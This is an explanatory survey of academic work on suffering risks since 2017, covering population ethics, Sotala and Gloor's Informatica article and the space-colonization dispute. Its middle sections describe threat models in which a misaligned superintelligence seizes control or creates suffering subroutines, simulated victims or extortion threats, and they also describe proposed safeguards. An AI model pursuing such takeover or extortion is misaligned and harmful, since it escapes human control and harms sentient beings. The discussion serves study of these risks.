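# Suffering risks in academic philosophy and risk research since 2017

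## What a suffering risk is, and what counts as academic uptake

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the possibility of an outcome with severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Most of the outcomes discussed involve a civilization that has spread beyond Earth, because only then could enough minds exist for suffering to reach that scale. These might be digital minds that suffer while doing useful work, or wild animals that settlers carry to other planets. S-risks are closely related to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Small research groups close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, developed the idea in the 2010s. Since 2017 it has also appeared in academic journals.

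Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of suffering, more or less coined the phrase. His essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised up to 2019) estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness. The Foundational Research Institute, a small group in Berlin later renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk, made such outcomes its main concern. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out its case in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). Daniel's *S-risks* (2017) presented the idea on the institute's behalf to newcomers at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The first journal article, Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), distinguished three kinds of suffering outcome by how much of the population suffers and for how long. A second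 organization, the Center for Reducing Suffering, now promotes the same concept.

### Suffering risks and existential risks

The standard account of existential risk comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts such risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a "flawed realisation" in which humanity masters technology but makes dismal use of it, and ruin at some later date. A flawed realisation is a future with only a small part of the value it could have had. This class includes both a rich universe in which nobody is conscious and a universe full of torment, although most people would think the second far worse. Bostrom's chart of risks allows for this difference by including, in parentheses, a "hellish" level of severity beyond "crushing", but he sets that possibility aside in an endnote.

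In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor used an example to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. Suppose the future contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. There are still ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one, so humanity has come very close to its full potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred. But the added suffering is catastrophic by the standards of life on Earth. If everyone instead dies painlessly before leaving Earth, none of these lives comes about, and the catastrophe is existential but not an s-risk. If civilization spreads but all 10³⁵ lives are miserable, with no way back, the catastrophe is both.

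The answer for cases between these clear ones depends on one's values. Daniel introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risk, but then allowed an exception for a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. People who agree on all the facts about that universe could still disagree about whether it fulfills humanity's potential or is an existential catastrophe, depending on whether they think the happiness outweighs the suffering.

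The definition has come in two versions. Daniel compared the suffering with all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far, and Sotala and Gloor adopted this almost word for word. Althaus and Gloor compare it with the suffering we should expect in the future and could do something about. An event that added a thousand times Earth's total so far would meet the first definition, but it might not meet the second if the future will contain enormous suffering anyway. The first is easier to apply because it doesn't require an estimate of future suffering, and it is the version used above.

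### Astronomical numbers and longtermism

The huge populations in these examples go back to Bostrom's estimates of how much life a settled universe could hold. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Settling space raises the figure to 10³⁴ years of biological human life. If future minds run on computers, it becomes 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience, or about 10⁵² lives. The last estimate assumes that one star can power 10⁴² computer operations per second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷. That amounts to 10²⁵ minds per star, so one star could support all the unhappy beings in Althaus and Gloor's example.

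Bostrom used the numbers to argue for preventing extinction. He assumed that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they are lived. On these assumptions, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves, in expectation, 10⁸ of the 10¹⁶ possible lives on Earth, a hundred times as many as saving a million people. The same calculation applies to bad lives. If one in a billion of the 10⁵² lives were hellish, there would be 10⁴³ hellish lives. Sotala and Gloor use this reasoning to argue that, with populations so large, a small unhappy fraction is enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Anyone who rejects the numbers as too speculative therefore loses much of the case for worrying about either extinction or suffering risks.

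The numbers matter for present decisions only if the far future does. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter greatly, or matter most, in deciding what to do. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which DiGiovanni wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2023, divides this view into a moral claim, that future beings count and may be the great majority, and an empirical claim, that we can predictably help them. The empirical claim is more open to challenge. Critics point out that an action's remote effects may be so hard to foresee that we have no idea whether it helps or harms, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. DiGiovanni replies that the world may soon enter a state that will last for a very long time, such as control by an AI system with fixed goals. We would then need to foresee only which lasting state an action makes more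 likely. That requires a much shorter forecast, but we would still have to know which lasting states are prone to vast suffering, and DiGiovanni grants that this could be very hard.

### The ethics of creating lives

Comparing futures with different populations requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The simplest is the total view, which ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, counting suffering as negative. In her 2017 survey *Population axiology*, Greaves expresses the value of an outcome on this view as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. Zero welfare marks the point at which a life becomes worth living.

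If each happy life in the example has a value of +1 and each unhappy one −1, the total is 10³⁵ minus 10²⁵, so the unhappy lives offset only one part in ten billion of the happy lives' value. To cancel the happiness, each unhappy life would have to be ten billion times as bad as a happy life is good. This is why, as Greaves and Ord observe, the continuation and expansion of humanity are extremely important on the total view. On the same view, a future can also be worse than extinction. An empty universe has a value of zero and a universe of 10³⁵ miserable lives has a value of −10³⁵, so the drop from the happy future to the miserable one is twice the drop to extinction.

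The total view implies that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is a well-known objection to the view. Other theories avoid it but have other problems. Greaves reviews a series of proofs that no population axiology can satisfy every condition that looks compelling at first.

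Many people's intuitions conflict with the total view's claim that it is good to create happy people. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* divides the common view, called the procreation asymmetry, into two claims. There is a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. In the running example, this gives us a strong reason not to create the 10²⁵ miserable lives and no reason to create the 10³⁵ happy ones. It seems to follow that an empty universe would be better.

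The asymmetry holds that adding a miserable life is bad, while adding a good life is neutral. Building on work by the philosopher John Broome, Mogensen (2023) argues in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that people who accept this view have reason to deny that a future with some miserable lives among many good ones must be worse than no future. Suppose one person exists, with a welfare of 5. If adding a second person at 1 is neutral, the pair (5, 1) is not worse than the first person alone. The pair (4, 4) is better than (5, 1), because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So (4, 4) is not worse than one person at 5 either, even though the first person has lost welfare and the only other change is a neutral addition. Good lives can therefore cancel out a bad thing without themselves counting as good. Mogensen adds that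 neutral lives can cancel out good things in the same way, which makes it hard for a defender of the asymmetry to show that survival is better.

Other philosophers doubt the asymmetry itself. In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan argues that the moral difference between harming and benefiting supports only a weaker version, according to which there is a reason to create good lives.

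Negative utilitarianism goes further than the asymmetry. As Mogensen defines it, one outcome is worse than another if it contains a greater sum of ill-being, and no amount of well-being makes up for the difference. Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) is a narrower view, on which only some very deep suffering is beyond compensation. R. N. Smart made the classic objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958, arguing that everyone alive will suffer a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian should welcome a weapon that kills the whole human race painlessly.

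### Why the concern does not depend on negative utilitarianism

Worry about s-risks does not depend on negative utilitarianism, although the institute that originated the concept had openly suffering-focused views. Althaus and Gloor's essay uses an exchange rate, the number of units of happiness it takes, by a person's values, to make up for one unit of suffering. If this rate is *r*, the expected happiness of the future is *H* and its expected suffering is *S*, then the future is worth *H* − *rS*, and survival is good in expectation only if *H*/*S* is greater than *r*. On the total view *r* is 1, while for a negative utilitarian no finite *r* is high enough.

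People with different rates can disagree completely about extinction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor thought that *H*/*S* was probably above 1, perhaps well above it, but rejected the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private. By their estimate, then, a person with a rate of 1 should want humanity to survive. But lowering *S* without changing *H* improves the sum at every positive rate. Sotala and Gloor make a similar case for moral views other than utilitarianism. They argue that vast involuntary suffering would violate rights to autonomy or decent treatment, and that prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off, would want to help its victims first.

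This wide agreement is easy to reach, since hardly anyone thinks that suffering is good. Whether s-risks deserve priority is a separate question, and Daniel warned against conflating the two. The worst risk is not necessarily the one to work on, because it may be very unlikely, impossible to reduce, or already well handled by others. The institute's own writers have differed in emphasis on how likely s-risks are. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks were not much less likely than extinction through AI, whereas DiGiovanni wrote in 2023 that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. For someone with an exchange rate near 1, that difference could determine whether s-risks take priority.

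DiGiovanni also argues that preventing extreme suffering is a safe choice for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, because extreme suffering is bad under nearly all theories, while what counts as positively good varies between them. The usual reply is that ensuring survival is safer still, since it gives people time to find out what matters. That reply works only if the survivors keep control of events and act on what they learn, and in many s-risk scenarios they do neither.

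### Judging uptake

A paper takes up the term "suffering risk" when it uses the term and cites the literature on such risks. It takes up the idea when it treats futures dominated by suffering as a serious possibility, with or without the term. Taking up the idea does not prove that this literature influenced the paper. In 2011, five years before Althaus and Gloor's essay, Parfit was already asking whether the good in humanity's future would outweigh the suffering, and he leaned toward yes. A philosopher who raises the question today may have got it from Parfit or thought of it independently.

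Whether a paper is good evidence of uptake also depends on who wrote it. The originating community consists of the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), the Center for Reducing Suffering, and authors they have employed or published. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs between 2009 and 2026, and that much work can make a subject look established before anyone else has written about it. Adjacent authors, such as Mogensen, who wrote for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, work at institutes with ties to effective altruism or existential-risk research, but not at the suffering-focused organizations. Outside authors have no known tie to either group, so their papers are the best evidence that the concept has spread.

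An author with a university affiliation may still belong to the originating community. Knutsson (2025) does, since *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* lists both Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering as affiliations. The word "purported" in the title suggests that even an author from this community can analyze astronomical suffering without claiming that it is likely.

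Publication in a journal shows that editors, usually with advice from referees, found a paper worth printing, and it gives other scholars a stable text to cite and criticize. It does not show that the editors agreed with the paper, or that experts in every field it touches have checked it. Sotala and Gloor's article appeared in *Informatica*, a computing journal, though much of its case for the severity of s-risks is moral philosophy. Both listed the Foundational Research Institute as their affiliation and already held the concept, so the article put it into the academic record but does not show that other scholars had taken it up.

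Counting papers or citations has its own limits. Bostrom once compared the number of academic papers on human extinction with the numbers on dung beetles, *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate to show how little attention extinction received. Such a count measures attention but not agreement. A count based on a phrase search also misses work that discusses the idea in other words.

A citation is also not an endorsement. A citation index would record one page of Mogensen only as a citation of Knutsson, although Mogensen's response to negative utilitarianism there is mixed. Mogensen cites an earlier paper by Knutsson for a gap in Smart's objection to the theory. Killing all humans would leave the animals, whose suffering might go on, so negative utilitarianism does not straightforwardly favor human extinction. Mogensen accepts this correction, then says that few contemporary philosophers take negative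 utilitarianism seriously, but that there is something compelling in its central thought, that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure does not.

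## 2017: the first journal article, on superintelligence as cause or cure

In their December 2017 article, Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans in almost every kind of thinking, could either cause astronomical suffering or prevent it, depending on its goals. They also claim that s-risks are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability. Their case for the severity is much stronger than for the probability.

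The Slovenian journal *Informatica* published the article in a special issue on superintelligence. According to the front matter of Informatica's *Special Issue* (2017), at least two referees from outside the author's country must accept a paper, and Sotala and Gloor thank two anonymous reviewers. In the contents list, Informatica's *Vol 41, No 4 (2017)*, seven papers on superintelligence come before ordinary computing papers on subjects such as digital watermarks and mobile learning in elementary schools.

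At least three of the four guest editors who selected the article had ties to effective altruism or to research on existential risk. *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (Gams, 2017) describes their backgrounds. Roman Yampolskiy and Matthijs Maas were associates of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to the survival of civilization. Ryan Carey was affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had edited the *Effective Altruism Handbook*. Nell Watson, an engineer and futurist, advised the Lifeboat Foundation. Gams, the editor-in-chief, was less convinced of the issue's theme, writing that AI still lacked general intelligence and that perhaps people did not need to worry so much about a superintelligence that surpassed humans in every respect.

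No other journal article on s-risks seems to have appeared that year. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (2017), Carey and colleagues call s-risks a new category and don't mention suffering in their summaries of the other six papers. Sotala and Gloor found little research on the subject. Apart from Bostrom's work, most of what they cite on astronomical suffering is institute reports and web essays.

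### Fates worse than extinction

Sotala and Gloor set three conditions for a risk to be worth working on. The outcome must be severe enough, it must be reasonably probable, and work on it must be able to reduce its probability or severity. Sotala went through these conditions in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), and the host, Lucas Perry, gave an example for each condition of a risk that fails it. Losing a hair next week is certain but trivial. A stranger's threat to simulate 10⁴⁰ suffering minds unless you hand over a million dollars is too improbable to act on. The eventual death of the universe is severe and may be certain, but nobody can do anything about it.

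To argue that suffering risks are severe, Sotala and Gloor start from many people's belief that some fates are worse than death, and suggest that civilizations can likewise meet fates worse than extinction. Bostrom's chart had left the "hellish" level of severity empty, and they fill it in on a simplified version of the chart. For one person, the theft of a car is endurable, death is terminal, and long torture followed by death is hellish. For the whole world, the corresponding examples are a thinner ozone layer, extinction, and what they call a global hellscape.

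They support the claim about individuals with a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, a majority of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube, and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients had not necessarily experienced these conditions, so Sotala and Gloor add that some people in very poor health have chosen to die where the law allows voluntary euthanasia. This is good evidence that a life can be worse than death for the person living it. It is harder to show that a civilization's survival can be worse than its extinction, because nobody lives through the fate of a whole civilization, and the comparison therefore requires some way of adding up different people's lives.

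Sotala and Gloor use a simple form of the total view, counting each mostly happy life as +1 and each mostly unhappy one as −1. A world with four billion happy people and six billion unhappy ones has a sum of minus two billion, which is worse than an empty world. They call this a net suffering outcome. It describes a single point in time, so enough happy lives later on could still make the sum over all of history positive. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live, the result is a pan-generational net suffering outcome.

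Their remaining category, the astronomical suffering outcome, occurs if some fraction of a huge population suffers so much that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, even if the unhappy are a minority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala gave the example of one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people.

If one in a million of Bostrom's 10²⁵ minds around one star suffered terribly, there would be 10¹⁹ suffering minds. Demographers usually estimate that somewhat more than 100 billion (about 10¹¹) humans have ever lived, so that would be roughly a hundred million suffering minds for every human in history. Even if only one mind in a hundred trillion suffered, there would be about as many suffering minds around that star as humans who have ever lived.

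Including animals makes the comparison less one-sided, because the definition of an s-risk refers to all suffering on Earth. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. At that rate, reaching 10¹⁹ would take about 150 million years. Wild animals would add far more to Earth's total, especially if insects can suffer, so one star might not be enough for an astronomical suffering outcome. But they also cite an estimate that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies, and on that scale the objection is much weaker.

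Counting lives as +1 or −1 ignores both the intensity and the total amount of suffering. A world where 40 percent of people are under constant torture and 60 percent are mildly content is not a net suffering outcome, although many people would think it worse than an empty world. The world of ten billion people described above is a net suffering outcome, but its suffering might never vastly exceed all the suffering that has occurred on Earth, in which case it would not be an s-risk.

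### How different moral views rank these outcomes

On the total view, which classical utilitarians accept, happiness can outweigh suffering. Sotala and Gloor conclude that classical utilitarians would want to avoid astronomical and net suffering outcomes, but might accept them if doing so allowed even more happiness elsewhere or later. Classical utilitarians would avoid a pan-generational net suffering outcome under all circumstances, because no happiness would remain to outweigh it.

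Other theories add up things besides happiness, such as satisfied preferences, knowledge or human flourishing. Their supporters have an indirect reason to worry about s-risks, because minds in hellish conditions are unlikely to be flourishing or getting what they want.

Sotala and Gloor then describe several intuitions that give suffering extra weight. One is that helping existing people matters more than creating happy ones. Someone with this intuition would help a million people who are in pain now rather than bring ten million happy people into existence. Another, which underlies LTNU, is that nothing can compensate for torture-level suffering. A third, found in Epicurean and Buddhist thought, is that happiness is simply the absence of suffering, and pleasure is useful because it distracts us from discomfort and craving. On this view, adding happy people to the universe has no value in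 itself. Anyone who accepts one of these ideas has less reason to tolerate suffering for the sake of a larger and happier civilization.

Sotala and Gloor leave out intuitions that point the other way because they only want to show that many people would consider s-risks important. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala acknowledged that there are good arguments against the claim about torture, and that many effective altruists reject the view that existing people take priority over new ones.

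Differences between moral views matter most when reducing one risk increases the other. In the same interview, Sotala gave an example in which some other danger is about to wipe out humanity and an untested superintelligence might stop it. Everyone will die if the system stays off, but if it could malfunction and cause vast suffering, switching it on risks an outcome worse than extinction, and people with different values will disagree about whether to take the chance. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce at least one of the two risks without increasing the other, which people could support whatever their values.

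### Suffering that a superintelligence could prevent

A superintelligence could rule out suffering everywhere only if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival at the highest level. A world government could also be a singleton, but Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence is the most likely way for one to arise. They then ask what might go wrong if no singleton exists.

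One danger is competition, which can trap people in a situation that nearly everyone dislikes because anyone who behaves better will lose out. Sotala and Gloor borrow an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which all countries would gain by halving their armies and spending the money on infrastructure, but none has an incentive to go first. Something similar could happen in an economy where most workers are digital copies of human brains. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive than happy ones. If so, firms that used them would drive out firms that did not. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, though they would spend most of their time working. Sotala and Gloor reply that this forecast holds only if the most profitable minds happen to be contented.

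Sotala and Gloor also draw on psychology. Well-being depends on many things going right at once, so undirected change is more likely to harm it than improve it. Harm also tends to last longer. On average, people never fully recover from disability, widowhood or divorce, while the gain in well-being from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. As contrary evidence, they report a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than one might expect. They reply that life satisfaction is not the same as freedom from bad feelings, but don't discuss it further. All of this research is about humans, whose emotions evolved, so it may be a poor guide to digital minds, whose emotional makeup would depend on their design.

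The other danger is that technology will give cruel people new opportunities. Sadism is fairly rare today, but the Romans watched gladiators for entertainment, and many people still want criminals to suffer. With advanced technology, a society could keep prisoners alive indefinitely and torture them. Sotala and Gloor also imagine online games whose characters are conscious. This possibility matters mainly because of how many could suffer. A player of a computer game today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, so conscious characters could outnumber players by thousands to one.

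### West's and Shulman's reasons for optimism

Sotala and Gloor accept that hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake and that many people want the future to go well, but they observe that past technology has often caused great suffering anyway. Better ships made it possible to transport close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and industrial methods brought factory farming.

The article cites a reply that West published on an effective altruism forum in 2017. West thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy" and tolerate factory farming because it is the most efficient way to produce meat. If growing meat from cells became more efficient, the same laziness would end factory farming, much as machines reduced the demand for slave labor. West therefore expects that as technology improves, the easiest way of doing something will involve suffering less and less often.

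The argument depends on whether efficient technology can usually work without suffering. That is plausible for meat and farm labor, where suffering adds nothing to the product. It is less clear for the conscious game characters, since simulating a mind may be the easiest way to make a character behave realistically. West acknowledges that efficiency could lead to suffering in cases like this and does not claim to have ruled out s-risks.

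Carl Shulman made a different argument in a 2012 blog post. He assumed that computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy would be as efficient as hardware designed to produce as much pain as possible. If a civilization used a thousandth of its energy for the pleasure hardware and a ten-thousandth for the pain hardware, the hardware would produce ten times as much pleasure as pain. These amounts could be so large that ordinary lives would barely affect the total, so even a slight tendency toward kindness could make the future good on balance.

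Sotala and Gloor agree that this makes net suffering outcomes less likely, unless an uncaring singleton prevents anyone from building the pleasure hardware. But the civilization in the example still produces enormous pain. They add that someone might create optimized suffering to extort concessions from those who want to prevent it. Astronomical suffering outcomes therefore remain possible under Shulman's reasoning, and the technology he describes may even make them more likely.

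Knutsson (2017) questions the assumption that pleasure and pain are equally efficient, because nobody has explained what a unit of either would be. Similarly, we could not say whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce without first deciding how much fear equals how much pride. Even if hardware for pleasure and hardware for pain ran equally efficiently, one might be cheaper to build. In a later essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding adds that the best possible pleasure may not be as intense as the worst possible suffering. Some Epicureans, for instance, held that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Knutsson's objection weakens Shulman's case for optimism but doesn't support pessimism, because if nobody can compare the two quantities, nobody can show that pain would be the greater.

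### Suffering that a superintelligence could cause

A superintelligence with the wrong goals could itself cause the suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss three ways this might happen: suffering subroutines, mind crime and flawed realization.

In programming, a subroutine is a part of a program that carries out one task. A suffering subroutine is a smaller agent within a larger system that may suffer while it does its job. The idea goes back at least to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013). According to the argument, the fact that evolution arrived at pain suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide an animal's behavior. A superintelligence that needed vast numbers of robots or software agents might build them to feel pain for the same reason. Humans are partly restrained by empathy, which evolved among creatures that had to live together. A superintelligence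 without rivals would not have to live with others, so it might feel no reluctance to build agents that suffer.

Its workers might also feel distress but very little joy. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as the urge to escape when we are afraid. Positive emotions, in her theory, encourage open-ended activity such as play, through which we build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that supplied its workers with everything they needed might want the specific responses but have no use for play.

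How serious this is depends on what it takes to suffer. If suffering requires a complex self-model, an AI could probably avoid giving its workers one, and suffering subroutines would be less common. If very simple processes can suffer, suffering subroutines could be everywhere. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suggests that even simple software may be slightly sentient, but is undecided about how much moral weight such software deserves. If it deserves a lot, a friendly superintelligence may not be much of a cure. Tomasik points out that a utopia of simulated, blissful people might contain more suffering subroutines than a galaxy of paperclip factories, because human-like minds have many sophisticated parts. The amount of future computation could then matter more than how kindly those in power treat the minds they recognize.

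Sotala and Gloor describe several kinds of AI that might create suffering subroutines. An AI programmed to care only about humans would ignore suffering in other minds. One whose makers had failed to give it human values might not care about suffering at all. Even a utilitarian AI could create them. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. At that rate, a day spent designing painless robots would lose almost 10¹⁹, so an AI that took the figure literally might decide to use robots that suffer.

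Mind crime is Bostrom's term for the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. A superintelligence might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and then delete them. It might simulate the evolution of life to estimate how common other civilizations are, which could repeat all the suffering of wild animals. It might also create suffering minds as a threat against a rival that cares about them. Its designers might tell it to give every living human a planet or galaxy to run without rules, and some of those billions of owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty.

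In flawed realization, the AI's goals are close to human values but contain a serious mistake. For example, an AI might try to learn our values from history. In Victorian London, some people opposed anesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would give women improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to such attitudes could fill the universe with lives in which propriety mattered more than pain. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small error of this kind could cause much more suffering than goals unrelated to ours, which would give an AI less reason to create beings like us.

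In a footnote, they explain that this part of the article reprints material that had not been formally published. It comes from Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), a report that the Foundational Research Institute issued itself. The report groups the scenarios by how much control the AI's makers have. They might get exactly what they asked for but have bad values, narrowly miss a good outcome, or lose control altogether. Several of the dangers above, including the unregulated planets, come from this report.

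The article left out one argument from Gloor's report. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to turn nearly everything into paperclips, which would leave little room for other computations that might involve suffering. An AI whose only goal is to protect one paperclip might take over galaxies for safety, and could then devote almost all of their resources to research, simulations and defense. An AI with a modest goal could therefore cause more suffering than one with an unlimited goal. Gloor thought that this might also apply to systems whose only goal is their own reward signal.

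### Are s-risks as probable as extinction?

Sotala and Gloor do not estimate the probability of any of these scenarios, or of extinction. They say in the abstract that the two are comparable, but the rest of the article supports only the weaker claim that several routes to astronomical suffering are plausible. Carey and colleagues describe the claim more cautiously in their introduction to the issue, writing that the risks "may be" comparable.

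Perry pressed Sotala on this in the Future of Life Institute interview in June 2018. Sotala replied that it was impossible to give real probability estimates and that much depended on one's assumptions. Some people at the Foundational Research Institute thought that extreme suffering might be even more likely than extinction. But Sotala knew of no formal analysis of the causes of s-risks, or of extinction risks as a whole, that would allow a comparison.

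In the same issue of *Informatica*, as Carey and colleagues explain, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could combine to produce a disaster, to locate disagreements between experts about superintelligence. A fault tree for suffering subroutines would need at least four conditions. A superintelligence would have to take control and expand on a vast scale, its workers would have to be conscious, suffering would have to be useful or hard to avoid in building them, and the AI's goals would have to contain nothing that prevented the suffering. If each condition had a one in two chance once the earlier ones were met, the overall probability would be one in sixteen. With a one in ten chance for each, it would be one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Human extinction through AI does not depend on whether digital workers can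 suffer, which is a reason to think it more probable than this scenario. Other scenarios would add to the total probability of s-risks, but several of them also require conscious digital minds, so none of those could happen if such minds are impossible.

The two halves of the claim are also best supported by different outcomes. Pan-generational outcomes, in which suffering predominates over the whole of history, are the ones that are clearly worse than extinction, at least for people who add up welfare across lives. Astronomical outcomes are the easiest to believe in because they require only a small unhappy minority. Shulman's argument counts against the pan-generational outcomes but not the astronomical ones. An s-risk could therefore be fairly probable or worse than extinction without being both. To defend the full claim, Sotala and Gloor would need to show that the worst outcomes are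 about as probable as extinction, which they do not attempt.

### The proposed safeguards

The remaining condition is that people can reduce the risk by working on it. Sotala and Gloor's first recommendation is general research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. Most people do not want vast suffering, so an AI that shared their values should try to prevent it. Sotala and Gloor also favor measures against arms races, since developers in a hurry are more likely to neglect safety.

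This recommendation is in tension with their warning about flawed realization. If an AI with nearly human values can cause more suffering than one with completely alien values, partial progress on alignment could make matters worse. Gloor had addressed this problem in the 2016 report by proposing that researchers deal with the most dangerous near misses first, so that later progress would be less likely to end in one. Sotala and Gloor do not repeat the proposal, but they recommend several safeguards aimed specifically at bad outcomes.

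One is a fallback goal. The AI would have an ambitious main goal and a simpler backup, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. Avoiding the worst futures should be easier than achieving an ideal one, because an ideal future requires getting many details right. The difficulties are agreeing on the tests and making sure that the backup takes over when it should. The backup goal also needs careful thought, because rival AIs could threaten to create suffering in order to control a system that aims to reduce it. The description of fallback goals comes almost word for word from Gloor's report, although the footnote about reprinted material is attached only to the section on suffering caused by superintelligence.

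*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes another safeguard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI alignment, calls an outcome hyperexistential if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Suppose an AI contains a complete description of human values, *V*, and tries to maximize *V*. If a bug or an attacker reversed the sign, the AI would maximize −*V* and pursue what we hate most. Yudkowsky's solution is never to give an AI the full description. An AI that has no description of what we consider worse than death cannot aim for it, even if someone reverses its goal. This protects only against suffering that the AI pursues as a goal. An AI could still create suffering subroutines as a side effect of other goals, without any information about human values.

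Sotala and Gloor also call for research on how suffering arises in brains and algorithms. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated entirely by differences in well-being, moving toward greater bliss and away from lesser bliss. If that is possible, a civilization could build capable workers that never suffer. Game theory and decision theory might also help by showing how to make extortion unprofitable.

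Finally, Sotala and Gloor reconsider two rules for choosing under uncertainty. Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. They don't object to the rule as written, since an existential catastrophe can include a future of suffering, but they think people too often apply it as if extinction were the only danger. The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom rejected it because the worst result of any action is extinction, so following the rule would mean enjoying the present as if extinction were certain. Sotala and Gloor answer that extinction is not the worst result, and that following maximin therefore means avoiding the worst suffering outcomes. This meets Bostrom's objection, but maximin ignores probability, so it would require the same choice even if those outcomes were a million times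 less likely than extinction.

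## 2018 to 2023: the dispute over space colonization

The next notable argument about s-risks in a scholarly journal after 2017 concerned the settlement of space. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), published in *Futures*, Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, argued that a settled universe would be endlessly at war and that humanity should therefore delay settling space for as long as it can. The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in the same journal a year later. He agreed that s-risks belong in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space, but rejected almost every step of Torres's argument. Both already had ties to existential-risk research, since Torres had written an introduction to the subject and Ćirković had edited a book on global catastrophes with Bostrom.

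### The maxipok rule

Torres criticized Bostrom's maxipok rule, short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is one without existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to do as much good as possible and count future people equally.

The reasoning goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Counting digital minds, he estimated that every century of delay in settling our part of the universe loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, and Ćirković later put the figure at 10⁴⁶. Bostrom nevertheless put avoiding existential catastrophe ahead of speed. A settled universe could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose less than one percent of its value, while an existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of it. He concluded that raising the chance of avoiding such a catastrophe by one percentage point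 would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post about the dispute on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher presents Bostrom's paper as a case for settling space as soon as possible and leaves out the argument that reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

Maxipok does favor settling space eventually. If humanity never left Earth, it would achieve only a tiny part of what it could, and Bostrom counts such stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Settling several worlds might also let humanity survive a disaster that destroyed one of them. Torres disputes the second reason and recommends replacing maxipok with the maximin rule, which compares actions only by their worst possible results.

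If settling space would probably end in catastrophe, it makes an OK outcome less likely, so maxipok counts against it too. Whether humanity should wait therefore depends mainly on whether Torres's predictions are right, and less on the change of rule.

### Torres's case for delay

Torres summarized the argument in the magazine *Nautilus* in 2018. It combines evolutionary biology with international relations theory and was inspired by *Dark Skies*, a then-forthcoming book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Its first premise is that settlers will diverge. Each new planet or artificial habitat will expose its inhabitants to different evolutionary pressures, and people will also redesign their own bodies and brains, which will change them much faster. Over time there could be billions of species with different emotions, languages, religions and forms of government. Some might doubt that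 others were conscious, and so see no reason to spare them pain.

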